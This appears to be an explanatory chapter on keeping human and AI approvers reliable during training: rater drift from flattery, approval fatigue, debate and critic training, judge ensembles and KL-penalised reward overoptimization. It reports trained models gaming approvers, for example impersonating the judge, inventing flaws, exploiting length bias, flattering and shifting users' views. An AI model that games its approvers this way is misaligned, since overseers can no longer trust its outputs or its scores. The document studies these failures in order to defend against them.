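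Myopic training gives the agent no incentive to change the approver for later steps (Theorem 3.1), but the agent can still do so by accident. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out that removing an incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit it. An agent with no incentive to change people's preferences has no incentive to preserve them either. Krueger et al. think designers should often want this, because people should be free to change their preferences in response to good arguments or evidence.

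### Twenty-two flattering answers

Suppose a chatbot answers a series of questions for one rater. A sound answer scores 0.80 without flattery and 0.81 with it. A flawed answer with flattery scores 0.60, because the rater still notices the flaw. But each flattering answer makes the rater trust the chatbot a little more, which raises the flawed answer's score by 0.01 and leaves the other two unchanged.

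Myopic training favours the highest score, so the chatbot learns to give sound answers with flattery. After n of them, the flawed answer scores

0.60 + 0.01n

The flawed answer ties at 0.81 after 21 flattering answers and leads at 0.82 after 22. From then on, training favours it, although its value hasn't changed and nobody planned this. An auditor who checked any of the first 22 answers would have found a sound answer that included a compliment.

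The result changes if flattery slightly lowers approval at first. Suppose the sound but flattering answer scores 0.79, which is 0.01 less than the plain answer. A myopic agent then gives plain answers, and the rater's judgement never shifts. An agent trained on later rewards could still learn to flatter. It would lose 0.01 a step for 20 steps, then switch to the flawed answer, which matches the plain one at step 21 and pulls ahead by another 0.01 with each step after that. By step 27, its total would be higher than if it had always given plain answers. Myopia therefore prevents influence that lowers approval at first, but not influence that raises it immediately, as flattery often does.

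### How selection can restore the incentive

Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change that a learning system causes in its own future data, such as a change in its users. They call an incentive to cause such a shift hidden if the system doesn't act on it. Myopic training is one way to hide the incentive, but their experiments show how a system trained this way can still start acting on it.

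In one test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives the agent 0.5 more reward now but 1 less at the next step. Cooperating is like the flattery that scores 0.79, because the agent gives up some reward now to get more later. A myopic agent should defect, and agents trained with a discount factor γ of 0 nearly always learned to.

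The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains several agents at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each agent still learned myopically, but in large populations the agents often cooperated. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step and one that always defects earns −0.5, so selection copies the cooperators. This happened even when selection took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues think one reason is that an agent cooperating now probably cooperated last time too, so it is already receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation.

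Q-learning, a common algorithm that estimates the reward of each action, failed the test even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time with γ at 0. Its consecutive moves tended to match, so it mostly compared a reward of 0 for repeated cooperation with a reward of −0.5 for repeated defection. Setting γ to 0 therefore doesn't always make an agent myopic.

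A developer runs an outer loop of this kind when they compare several versions of a chatbot, each with its own group of users, by average rating over a month. If one version happens to flatter more, and its users grow more lenient during that time, the developer will keep that version. This could happen even if flattery lowers approval at first, a case that myopic training alone would have prevented.

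Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where a recommender predicts what users will click. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users came back more often if they were shown things they liked. Selection among 20 recommenders produced accurate predictions sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. At equal accuracy, selection increased this drift only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that only fairly capable systems learn to improve their predictions by changing users' interests. The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so the results can't show how easily real readers' interests change.

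The site's audience also typically shrank to a single type of user. If the people who dislike a system stop using it, its ratings can rise without anyone changing their mind. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 500 people in which 54.6% chose to continue with a sycophantic chatbot over a neutral and a challenging one. If the others left, a developer who relied on users' ratings would get them mostly from people who like flattery.

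### The approver's earlier and later standards

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose reward function depends on their state of mind, which the AI's actions can change. In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would rate this −100 today, but 100 once it had turned him into a conspiracy theorist. If he scores each step as he feels at the time, a myopic agent, which considers only the immediate reward, leaves him alone. But an agent trained over three or more steps learns to convert him, because later rewards make up for the first loss.

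That protection depends on when Bob gives his score. If he gives it after the material has converted him, the score is 100, so converting him is the best action even for a myopic agent. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles this case, because raters judge a response after reading it.

Myopia can also make influence worse. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender can show a user clickbait, which earns more engagement now but leaves the user disillusioned with later recommendations. A myopic recommender always chooses the clickbait, while one with a longer horizon avoids it because the user's disillusionment lowers its later rewards. Carroll and colleagues say this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

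This doesn't settle which Bob should do the scoring. Today's Bob wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them, while the Bob who believes them wants to see them always, even if he stops believing. No policy is best by both standards. The numbers alone don't justify dismissing the believer as a product of manipulation, because Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can fit a story in which the influence seems welcome. For example, a tutor who gets a reluctant child to enjoy reading also replaces one set of standards with another.

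Value on reflection has the same problem, since it may depend on whether the approver reflects before or after the agent has influenced them. The timing doesn't matter for the painkiller answer, since flattery doesn't change the pharmacology. But how warm a chatbot should be is partly a matter of taste, so if a rater's score for warm answers rises over a month, it may be unclear whether their approval error has grown or their taste has changed.

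Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose standards count and find flaws in all of them. One lets the AI act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to the AI doing nothing, which in Bob's case means the AI can't act.

### What happens to people over many steps

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this effect with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

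Each tester saw one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic also published the result to promote an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the drop is large and is evidence against very short steps, which require more approvals. In normal use, people approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. Plans may have more flaws, but people may also examine a few large decisions more closely than many small ones.

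Unlike fatigue, trust depends on how the agent has behaved. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) saw less point in checking an AI system's work after it had repeatedly succeeded. One started checking again after the AI cited an article that didn't exist, which they said "snapped me out of it". This kind of trust is often reasonable, but it means that approvers do less checking when an agent with a long record of sound work gives a flawed answer. If they miss the flaw, nothing prompts them to look harder next time.

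Experienced users let Claude Code work unsupervised for longer but also interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual, according to an analysis of millions of interactions described in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They may have been moving their attention to where it was most useful, not just becoming more lenient, but the data don't show whether they caught more mistakes.

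The best evidence on flattery over time comes from Ibrahim and colleagues, who assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal decisions, many chosen because uncritical support could do harm. Throughout, people found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the neutral one and said they were more likely to follow its advice. They also felt more understood by it at the start, and this gap widened over time.

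This only partly supports the flattery example. Only feeling understood rose from session to session, while other measures, such as how good or certain people felt afterwards, stayed level or fell slightly. The study therefore shows that flattery had a steady advantage and that people grew more attached to the flatterer, but it didn't separately test whether they became more willing to approve bad answers. Even a single conversation can affect how someone approaches the next one. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who had one conversation with a sycophantic AI trusted it more and were more likely to say they would return.

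The effects over longer periods are mostly unknown. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that controlled trials of repeated chatbot use typically last only weeks, while a professional rater might score one company's models for years. There is good evidence that approvers change, but none of the studies described here trained an agent on people's scores as those scores shifted, so there is not yet good evidence that training leads agents to exploit the change.

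### Keeping the approver steady

Rotating raters spreads the influence out. If ten raters take turns, the flawed answer in the flattery example takes the lead after 220 flattering answers instead of 22. This only delays the problem unless the influence fades between turns. Suppose each rater loses 5% of it before their next turn. It then levels off at

0.01 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 0.19

so the flawed answer never scores above 0.79 and never overtakes the sound one.

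Rotating raters can't remove a change they all share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that if working conditions push many raters in the same direction, averaging their labels leaves the bias in place. They focus on stress rather than flattery, and so far they have a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data. The same reasoning applies to a pool of raters who have all come to overrate flattering answers.

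In the closest experiment to rotation, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that the next learner to arrive would benefit from any influence. This lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to near the level without selection, though in one setting it still reached 20%. The method did not work well on the simulated news site. Moving chatbots between raters would also do little in the flattery example, because every chatbot flatters for its own immediate reward and the next one gets a rater who has become more lenient.

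The main drawback of rotation is lost context. Someone who takes over at step 20 must first read the previous 19 steps, flattery included, to judge where the task is going. Developers can blind raters by hiding the earlier steps or removing the flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues made their neutral chatbot in a similar way, using a second language model call to strip validating language from its replies. But a rater who can't see the earlier steps can't tell whether the latest one contradicts them, and a rater who sees only stripped text can't judge the tone users will get.

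A frozen approver avoids drift. If a reward model learned its scores before the flattery began, its score for the flawed answer stays at 0.60 throughout training. An AI judge also needs a fresh context for each score, since earlier flattery in its prompt could sway it. But a frozen approver keeps its original mistakes, and training can find them at any point. It can also keep applying standards that people have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Retraining on his new ratings might not help, because by then the chatbot may have reinforced his old views.

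Developers can also check raters against cases with known or fixed answers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF study, guarded against "labeler drift" by including comparisons between a baseline model's summaries and reference summaries in most batches. The raters' preference between the two stayed roughly constant, which is reassuring about their general standards. But such checks detect only drift that affects the chosen cases. In the flattery example, a check made up of plain answers would miss the drift, because only the score of the flawed answer with flattery has changed.

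Passing a few attention checks is weak evidence that a person's judgement is steady. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) analysed 2,571 people who each labelled 200 images, with ten attention checks mixed in. Only 18 lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their session. Of the three people the study picked out as showing clear drift, two had passed the attention checks.

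Ordinary inconsistency makes drift harder to measure. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled examples of a rhetorical device in research papers, including 80 hidden repeats each. They gave the same label again to only 61 and 67 of these repeats. One person's rate of "annoying" labels for recent papers rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, but only two of that person's repeats changed to "annoying", too few to confirm a shift. A developer trying to detect the decline that Anthropic reports, from 17% to 5%, would learn little from ten planted commands per period, because the approver would catch one or two early on and probably none or one later. Planting hundreds would take up much of the approver's time and add to their fatigue.

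Limiting the agent's memory protects the approver less than one might expect. The chatbots in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues kept no record of earlier conversations, yet users felt increasingly understood, because the users remembered. Without memory, it is harder for a chatbot to save its flawed answers for the most lenient raters, since it has no record of how often it has flattered someone. But it also loses their corrections, so they have to explain themselves again. Developers could instead limit the approver's exposure by ending sessions well before the fiftieth prompt, but they would have to hire more people. Even early in their sessions, though, Anthropic's testers let through about five of every six dangerous commands.

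## Helping the approver with critiques, debate and ensembles

Developers can also help approvers notice more, since keeping their standards steady doesn't correct the mistakes they started with. A critic, usually another AI model, can point out flaws in the agent's work before the approver scores it. In a debate, the agent and the critic both earn rewards for convincing the approver, who acts as judge. An ensemble combines the scores of several approvers.

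### What a critique does to the score

In the earlier example of two answers, the sound one was worth 0.8 and scored 0.8, while the flawed but persuasive one was worth 0.3 and scored 0.9. Suppose a critic now comments on each answer before the approver scores it. The critic finds the flaw in the persuasive answer, whose score drops to 0.5, but only a quibble in the sound answer, whose score drops to 0.75. Both scores are still wrong, but training now favours the sound answer.

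A critic can also do damage. If its objections persuade the approver to reject everything, a sound answer and a flawed one might both score 0.05, which leaves the agent almost nothing to learn from. If invented objections are more persuasive against sound answers than against flawed ones, the approver would judge better without the critic.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites studies from 2022 and 2024 in which critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. The 2022 study also found that larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticize.

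Developers can use the same model as both agent and critic. This may help with the plagiarized analysis, because a critic trained on the same data as the agent might recognize a passage that the approver has never read. But the critic may also share the agent's false beliefs. If both believe the wrong painkiller is safe, the critique won't mention the danger.

### From critique to debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two agents against each other. The agents take turns making short statements, and a human judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. OpenAI explained at the time that a debate can narrow to ever simpler factual disputes until it reaches a claim that a person can judge directly. In the painkiller case, the dispute might narrow to whether a drug reference warns against combining the drug with blood thinners,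 which a rater who knows no pharmacology can look up.

Recent experiments mostly use a lopsided version, in which an agent gives an answer a, a critic gives a critique c, and the judge's score is J(a,c). With ideal play, the agent chooses

the answer a that maximizes the minimum of J(a,c) over all critiques c

so it looks for the answer that best survives the strongest critique.

Early tests of debate often used reading comprehension. Debate could help when the debaters saw a passage that the judge couldn't, but the advantage shrank when the judge could read it too. Elasky and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the gain came from debaters supplying evidence, not from better checking. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training the debaters made judges more accurate, also on reading comprehension with a hidden passage.

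### Training against a weaker judge

The most direct test of debate as a remedy for one-step gaming comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with rewards from a smaller, frozen judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) The judge got about 67% of the held-out problems right when it solved them itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

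They compared four kinds of training:

- **No critic:** the judge read the agent's solution and decided whether the final answer was correct.
- **One critique:** the judge also read a critique of the solution.
- **Critique and rebuttal:** the agent replied to the critique before the judge decided.
- **Answer key:** the agent earned 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, with no judge.

The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the agent, the agent earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. One model learned both roles, and it could reason privately before writing each turn. The judge never saw the answer key, which the researchers used to measure how often the judge's verdicts were right.

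Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The agent learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. It did this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training, and almost always by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

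With a critic, the agent took longer to reach its peak accuracy but then stayed near it.

| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Reliability of the judge's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 72.6% | Fell steadily |
| One critique | 74.7% | Stayed stable for much longer |
| Answer key | 77.3% | No judge |

The researchers measured reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts no better than chance. It accounts for both wrong answers the judge accepts and right answers it rejects, so it can reveal gaming by either player.

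The gain in peak accuracy is small, though it closes about 45% of the gap to training with the answer key. These figures come from three runs without a critic, four with one and one with the key. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident, because their calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The lasting accuracy matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and would probably train the unassisted agent past that point.

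With one critique, the agent acts once and receives one score, so the training is still myopic. Letting the agent rebut the critique makes the training non-myopic, because the opening solution then gets credit for a verdict that the later rebuttal helped to win. Training could therefore favour solutions that set up a persuasive rebuttal.

### When the critic games the judge

The critic also acts once and earns approval for it, so it can learn to game the approver within that single step. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias towards long text. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed.

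The critic may have an advantage because it sees the solution first and can tailor its attack, while the agent has to write something that withstands any attack. The critic also gets more reward when the judge rejects a correct solution. A critic told to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions learned the same nitpicking as one told to argue against the agent. The "Honest Broker" critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later.

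Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by penalizing critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. The critic still used bold type, capitals and insistent claims that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. At 150 words it became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, although the agent's accuracy held. A subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, so the limits may lead the judge to accept a wrong solution. Kenton and colleagues think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way.

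Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't require the critic to be honest. They compare it to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts, and they plan to use only the agent's first answer after training. This is reasonable because only errors that differ between answers change which one training favours. In one experiment, the researchers prompted the critic to mislead a weakened judge. The critic fabricated arithmetic errors and the judge's verdicts became less reliable, yet the agent's accuracy improved about as much as with an ordinary critic. The collapse without word limits suggests that a dishonest critic does harm training when it can get almost anything rejected.

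To weaken the judge, the researchers turned off its private reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the agent gamed this judge faster than it gamed the standard one. One critique made the weakened judge's verdicts more stable, and adding a rebuttal brought its accuracy close to that of the standard judge with one critique. In preliminary runs, rebuttals didn't help the standard judge. The extra round didn't make the debate more honest. The critic invented quotations, and the agent answered with capital letters and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

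It is also hard to train a critic to convince a judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues froze the agent and trained only the critic, using the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for classifying them correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were noisy or slow to change.

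*MADA-RL* (2026) describes a critic whose reward doesn't depend on persuasion. The critic reads other agents' solutions, gives its own answer and earns 2 points if it is correct, plus a term for length. Training then subtracts twice the other agents' average accuracy on that problem, so a correct answer is worth about 2 points when they all failed and about 0 when they all succeeded. The critic gains nothing by bluffing, but developers can train it only on problems with known answers.

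### Why the debate studies differ

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026), which also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. The agent became more accurate in that study too, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques.

Kenton and colleagues point to the difficulty of the problems. Wells and colleagues' model had nearly mastered its problems before training, and the judge was already accurate, so a critic had few real errors to find and could do better by inventing some. Kenton and colleagues think the easy problems are also why the model's reasoning was limited to 768 tokens. Their own study used harder problems, more capable models and short critiques, so the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered. The results are also closer than they look, because Kenton and colleagues'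 critics exploited the judge too until the researchers limited the length of the critiques.

Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that frozen critics did no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic must learn alongside the agent. Gould and colleagues (2026) at Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, found no measurable benefit from optimizing the critic. They simulated optimization without training any models. For each question, they generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, then picked the solutions that the judge scored highest and the critiques that lowered the score most.

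Picking solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy on programming problems, even as the agent won more often. Adding an unoptimized critic reversed the drop in accuracy. Choosing the strongest of ten critiques made almost no further difference. Rebuttals raised accuracy on programming and visual logic puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs.

The difference may arise because training can produce a trick that works on nearly every problem, such as impersonating the judge, and a frozen critic can't adapt to it. Picking from a fixed pool for each question can't produce a new trick, so an ordinary critic may be enough. The study was also too small, with 28 questions in the main experiment, to rule out a modest benefit. Its critics had no private reasoning, so they sometimes raised several false objections before finding a real flaw, which could make the judge distrust them.

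Elasky and colleagues also tested debate without training. In their baseline, a model argued for its own answer. The debate version added a critic that could agree or disagree. The researchers measured how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones using macro-F1, which gives both kinds equal weight. They also checked how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the answer themselves.

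| Debater and judge | Task | Change in judge's score (points) | Judge checked for itself, without → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

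The last two changes are not statistically significant, and the first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognizing correct answers, and the judge kept checking. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's view instead of testing it. Because the two conditions were either both met or both unmet in each pairing, these five pairings can't show which one matters more. Rebuttals had almost no effect on the verdicts.

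In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), an updated account that adds mathematics, the same researchers say debate helps only when the judge is above a certain level of capability. This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' finding that a weakened judge benefited more from extra rounds. But Kenton and colleagues weakened a fairly capable model by stopping it from thinking at length, whereas a small model may lack the skill to check a critique at all. They also saw the main benefit build up during training, as the unassisted judge became less reliable, and a test without training can't detect that.

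### Combining several approvers

An ensemble relies on its members making different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) describes three ways to combine the scores of several reward models. The first takes the mean. The second, worst-case scoring, takes the lowest score. The third takes the mean and subtracts a multiple of the scores' variance to penalize disagreement.

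The table applies these methods to four invented answers, each with scores from three approvers. The penalty is half the variance.

| Answer | Value | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and ordinary | 7 | 7, 7, 7 | 7.0 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Fools one approver | 6 | 6, 6, 10 | 7.3 | 6 | 5.6 |
| Excellent, but one approver doesn't follow it | 9 | 9, 9, 4 | 7.3 | 4 | 4.6 |
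| Fools all three | 2 | 9, 9, 9 | 9.0 | 9 | 9.0 |

Averaging lets an agent gain by fooling one approver. The other two methods prevent this but also reject the excellent answer, much as Dai's rule would reject an action that the approver doesn't understand. All three methods give the highest score to the answer that fools everyone.

Coste and colleagues pointed out that worst-case scoring works as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the answer. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that this condition often doesn't hold. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, summarize the Eisenstein result as showing that reward models that already differed before learning from human ratings made a better ensemble than models that differed only in that last stage, but that agents could still exploit failures common to every member. Ensembles also take extra memory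 and computing power, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) looks for a way to estimate uncertainty from a single reward model.

### When the whole panel makes the same mistake

Suppose J approvers have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation ρ between them. Afrin and Shihab give the variance of their average error as

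σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

If the errors are independent, five approvers reduce the variance to 0.2σ². If the correlation is 0.5, five reduce it only to 0.6σ² and nine to 0.56σ². At that correlation, no number of approvers can bring it below 0.5σ², the variance with two independent approvers.

Real panels can be about this limited. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI judges from seven model families on tasks about how one statement relates to another. Together, the nine were worth about two independent votes, and the panel did not do meaningfully better than its best member.

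Disagreement among approvers can't reveal an error they all share. If three raters give the painkiller answer a nine, their scores alone can't show whether it deserves a nine or a two. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general, so a developer needs some evidence from outside the panel.

An agent can also make the same errors as its judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrated models that were less accurate than they were, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. The effect was largest for models from the judge's own family. Developers who use one company's models as agent, critic and judge should therefore expect all three to miss some of the same mistakes.

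In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied how an error shared by judges affects the models trained with them. They trained two models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. Judges set to be strict tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of states that no longer exist, such as Yugoslavia. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, correctly named former-state capitals in only 12 of the 750 training questions, and one judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training with that judge, the model was tested on new questions and refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the phrase "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right.

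A majority vote of five judges, set to be equally strict, rejected 10 or 11 of the same kind of training answers, and the two models then refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known. Here the judges underrated good answers. When a judge accepted a wrong answer, the model mostly memorized it for that one question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. However, a preference for long answers spread to new questions in all eight runs that tested it. Kenton and colleagues similarly found that learning to convince a judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning to solve them. An error the whole panel makes about a style or type of question is therefore likely to do more harm than scattered factual errors.

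### Judgements without a known answer

Kenton and colleagues' debaters learned without the answer key, so developers could train debaters the same way on tasks that have none. But the researchers needed the key to see whether the training was working. A developer without an answer key could still tell from the win rate that a critic was winning nearly every debate, but would have much more trouble noticing a gradual decline in the judge's reliability.

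A judge can also check objections more easily in mathematics. If a critic claims that a solution divides by zero in the third line, the judge can look at that line, but the judge has no calculation to check when a critic complains that a letter of condolence is too formal. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones in cases like the letter.

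Mathematics may be the harder test in one respect. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and an answer can be right even if the reasoning contains a mistake, so a judge who found a flaw might still have to solve the whole problem. An approver scoring the quality of an argument may only need to find a serious flaw.

The painkiller question falls between these cases because it has an established answer that the rater doesn't know. A critic could point to a drug reference, but some of the judges that Elasky and colleagues tested checked less after a critic had spoken.

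To test debate on tasks without known answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful judge, held out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. That judge may share the blind spots of the judge used in training. Afrin and Shihab show that even if its errors are independent, they will look like an error shared by the whole panel. Their correction uses two stand-ins whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact check and a held-out judge. There is no exact check for a letter of condolence, so one of the two stand-ins would probably have to be a person with time to think, which would take about as much effort as rating on reflection.

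## Limiting how hard each step is optimized against the approver

Critics and ensembles are meant to reduce the approver's errors. Developers can also accept the errors and limit how strongly training selects for answers that exploit them. An answer that fools the approver does little harm if the agent rarely gives it, and a chatbot that has only learned to imitate good examples may give it very rarely.

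### Penalizing distance from a reference policy

RLHF usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. It is called a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Let π₀ be the reference policy, usually the chatbot as it was before training on approval, and let π be the policy in training. Then

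KL = the average, over the answers π gives, of ln(π(a|s) / π₀(a|s))

KL is measured in nats, and an unchanged policy has a KL of 0. If a policy always gives an answer that the reference gives half the time, its KL is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the reference gives that answer only 1% of the time, the KL is ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

Training then looks for the policy that maximizes

average A(s,a) − β × KL

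where β sets the price of each nat. The best policy makes each answer's probability proportional to

π₀(a|s) × exp(A(s,a)/β)

In the earlier example, a sound answer scores 0.8, and a persuasive, flawed one scores 0.9 but is worth 0.3. If the reference gives the sound answer half the time and the flawed one 1% of the time, then after training the flawed answer is 0.02 × exp(0.1/β) times as likely as the sound one. That is about 0.05 times at β = 0.1 and about 440 times at β = 0.01. The two are equally likely when β is about 0.026.

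To see what happens to quality, suppose the remaining 49% of the reference's answers are evasive ones that score 0.5 and are worth 0.5.

| β | KL (nats) | Share of flawed answers | Average approval | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 1% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.3% | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 4.9% | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 0.03 | 1.45 | 36% | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 0.01 | 4.58 | 99.8% | 0.90 | 0.30 |

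As β falls to 0.1, training mostly replaces evasive answers with sound ones, but below 0.1 it increasingly replaces sound answers with flawed ones. Average approval rises with each row of the table, so a developer who had only the approval scores would pick the last row.

The penalty helps here because the flawed answer starts out rare. If the reference policy gave both answers equally often, the flawed one would be more likely than the other after training at every β, and 2.7 times as likely at β = 0.1. This matters for sycophancy because Yao and colleagues found that models already gave up their answers under pressure after supervised fine-tuning, the stage that usually supplies the reference policy. A KL penalty then keeps the chatbot close to a policy that is already sycophantic.

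### Picking the best of n answers

Developers can also use approval without training on it. In best-of-n selection, the chatbot writes n answers and the approver picks the one with the highest score. The resulting policy is at most

ln n − (n−1)/n

nats from the reference. The distance is exactly this if the chatbot never repeats an answer and scores never tie, and smaller otherwise. It grows slowly, from 1.4 nats for 10 answers to 5.9 for 1,000.

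In the example, the flawed answer wins whenever it appears among the n answers. With four answers, it appears about 4% of the time, and the average value is 0.76. With 100, it appears 63% of the time, and the average value falls to 0.48. The actual distance at n = 100 is about 2.5 nats, well below the limit of 3.6, because the chatbot has only three possible answers and so often repeats them.

### Over-optimization curves

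The standard measurements of this rise and fall come from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). To avoid the cost of human ratings, the researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters and called its output the gold score. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on preference labels generated by this model, and then optimized chatbots against the smaller models.

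If d is the square root of the KL, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d × (g − h × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (g − h × ln d)

where g and h are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise at first and later fall. Larger reward models had a smaller h, so optimization could go further before quality dropped. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is good evidence that the formula is more than a convenient fit.

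In these experiments, a stronger KL penalty made the chatbot end up closer to the reference, but at any given distance the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues compare the effect to stopping training early, and warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

Their curves also leave out the raters' own mistakes, because the gold score counts as the truth. Such an experiment would measure only half a point of the painkiller answer's 7.5-point error, the part that came from the reward model. One remedy they analyse is to collect fresh ratings and train a new reward model several times during training. Under some simplifying assumptions, splitting the training into k rounds adds h × d × ln k to the final gold score. This remedy has the same limit, because fresh ratings from people who know no pharmacology would still favour the wrong drug.

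*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for the reinforcement learning curves also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the over-optimization in these experiments.

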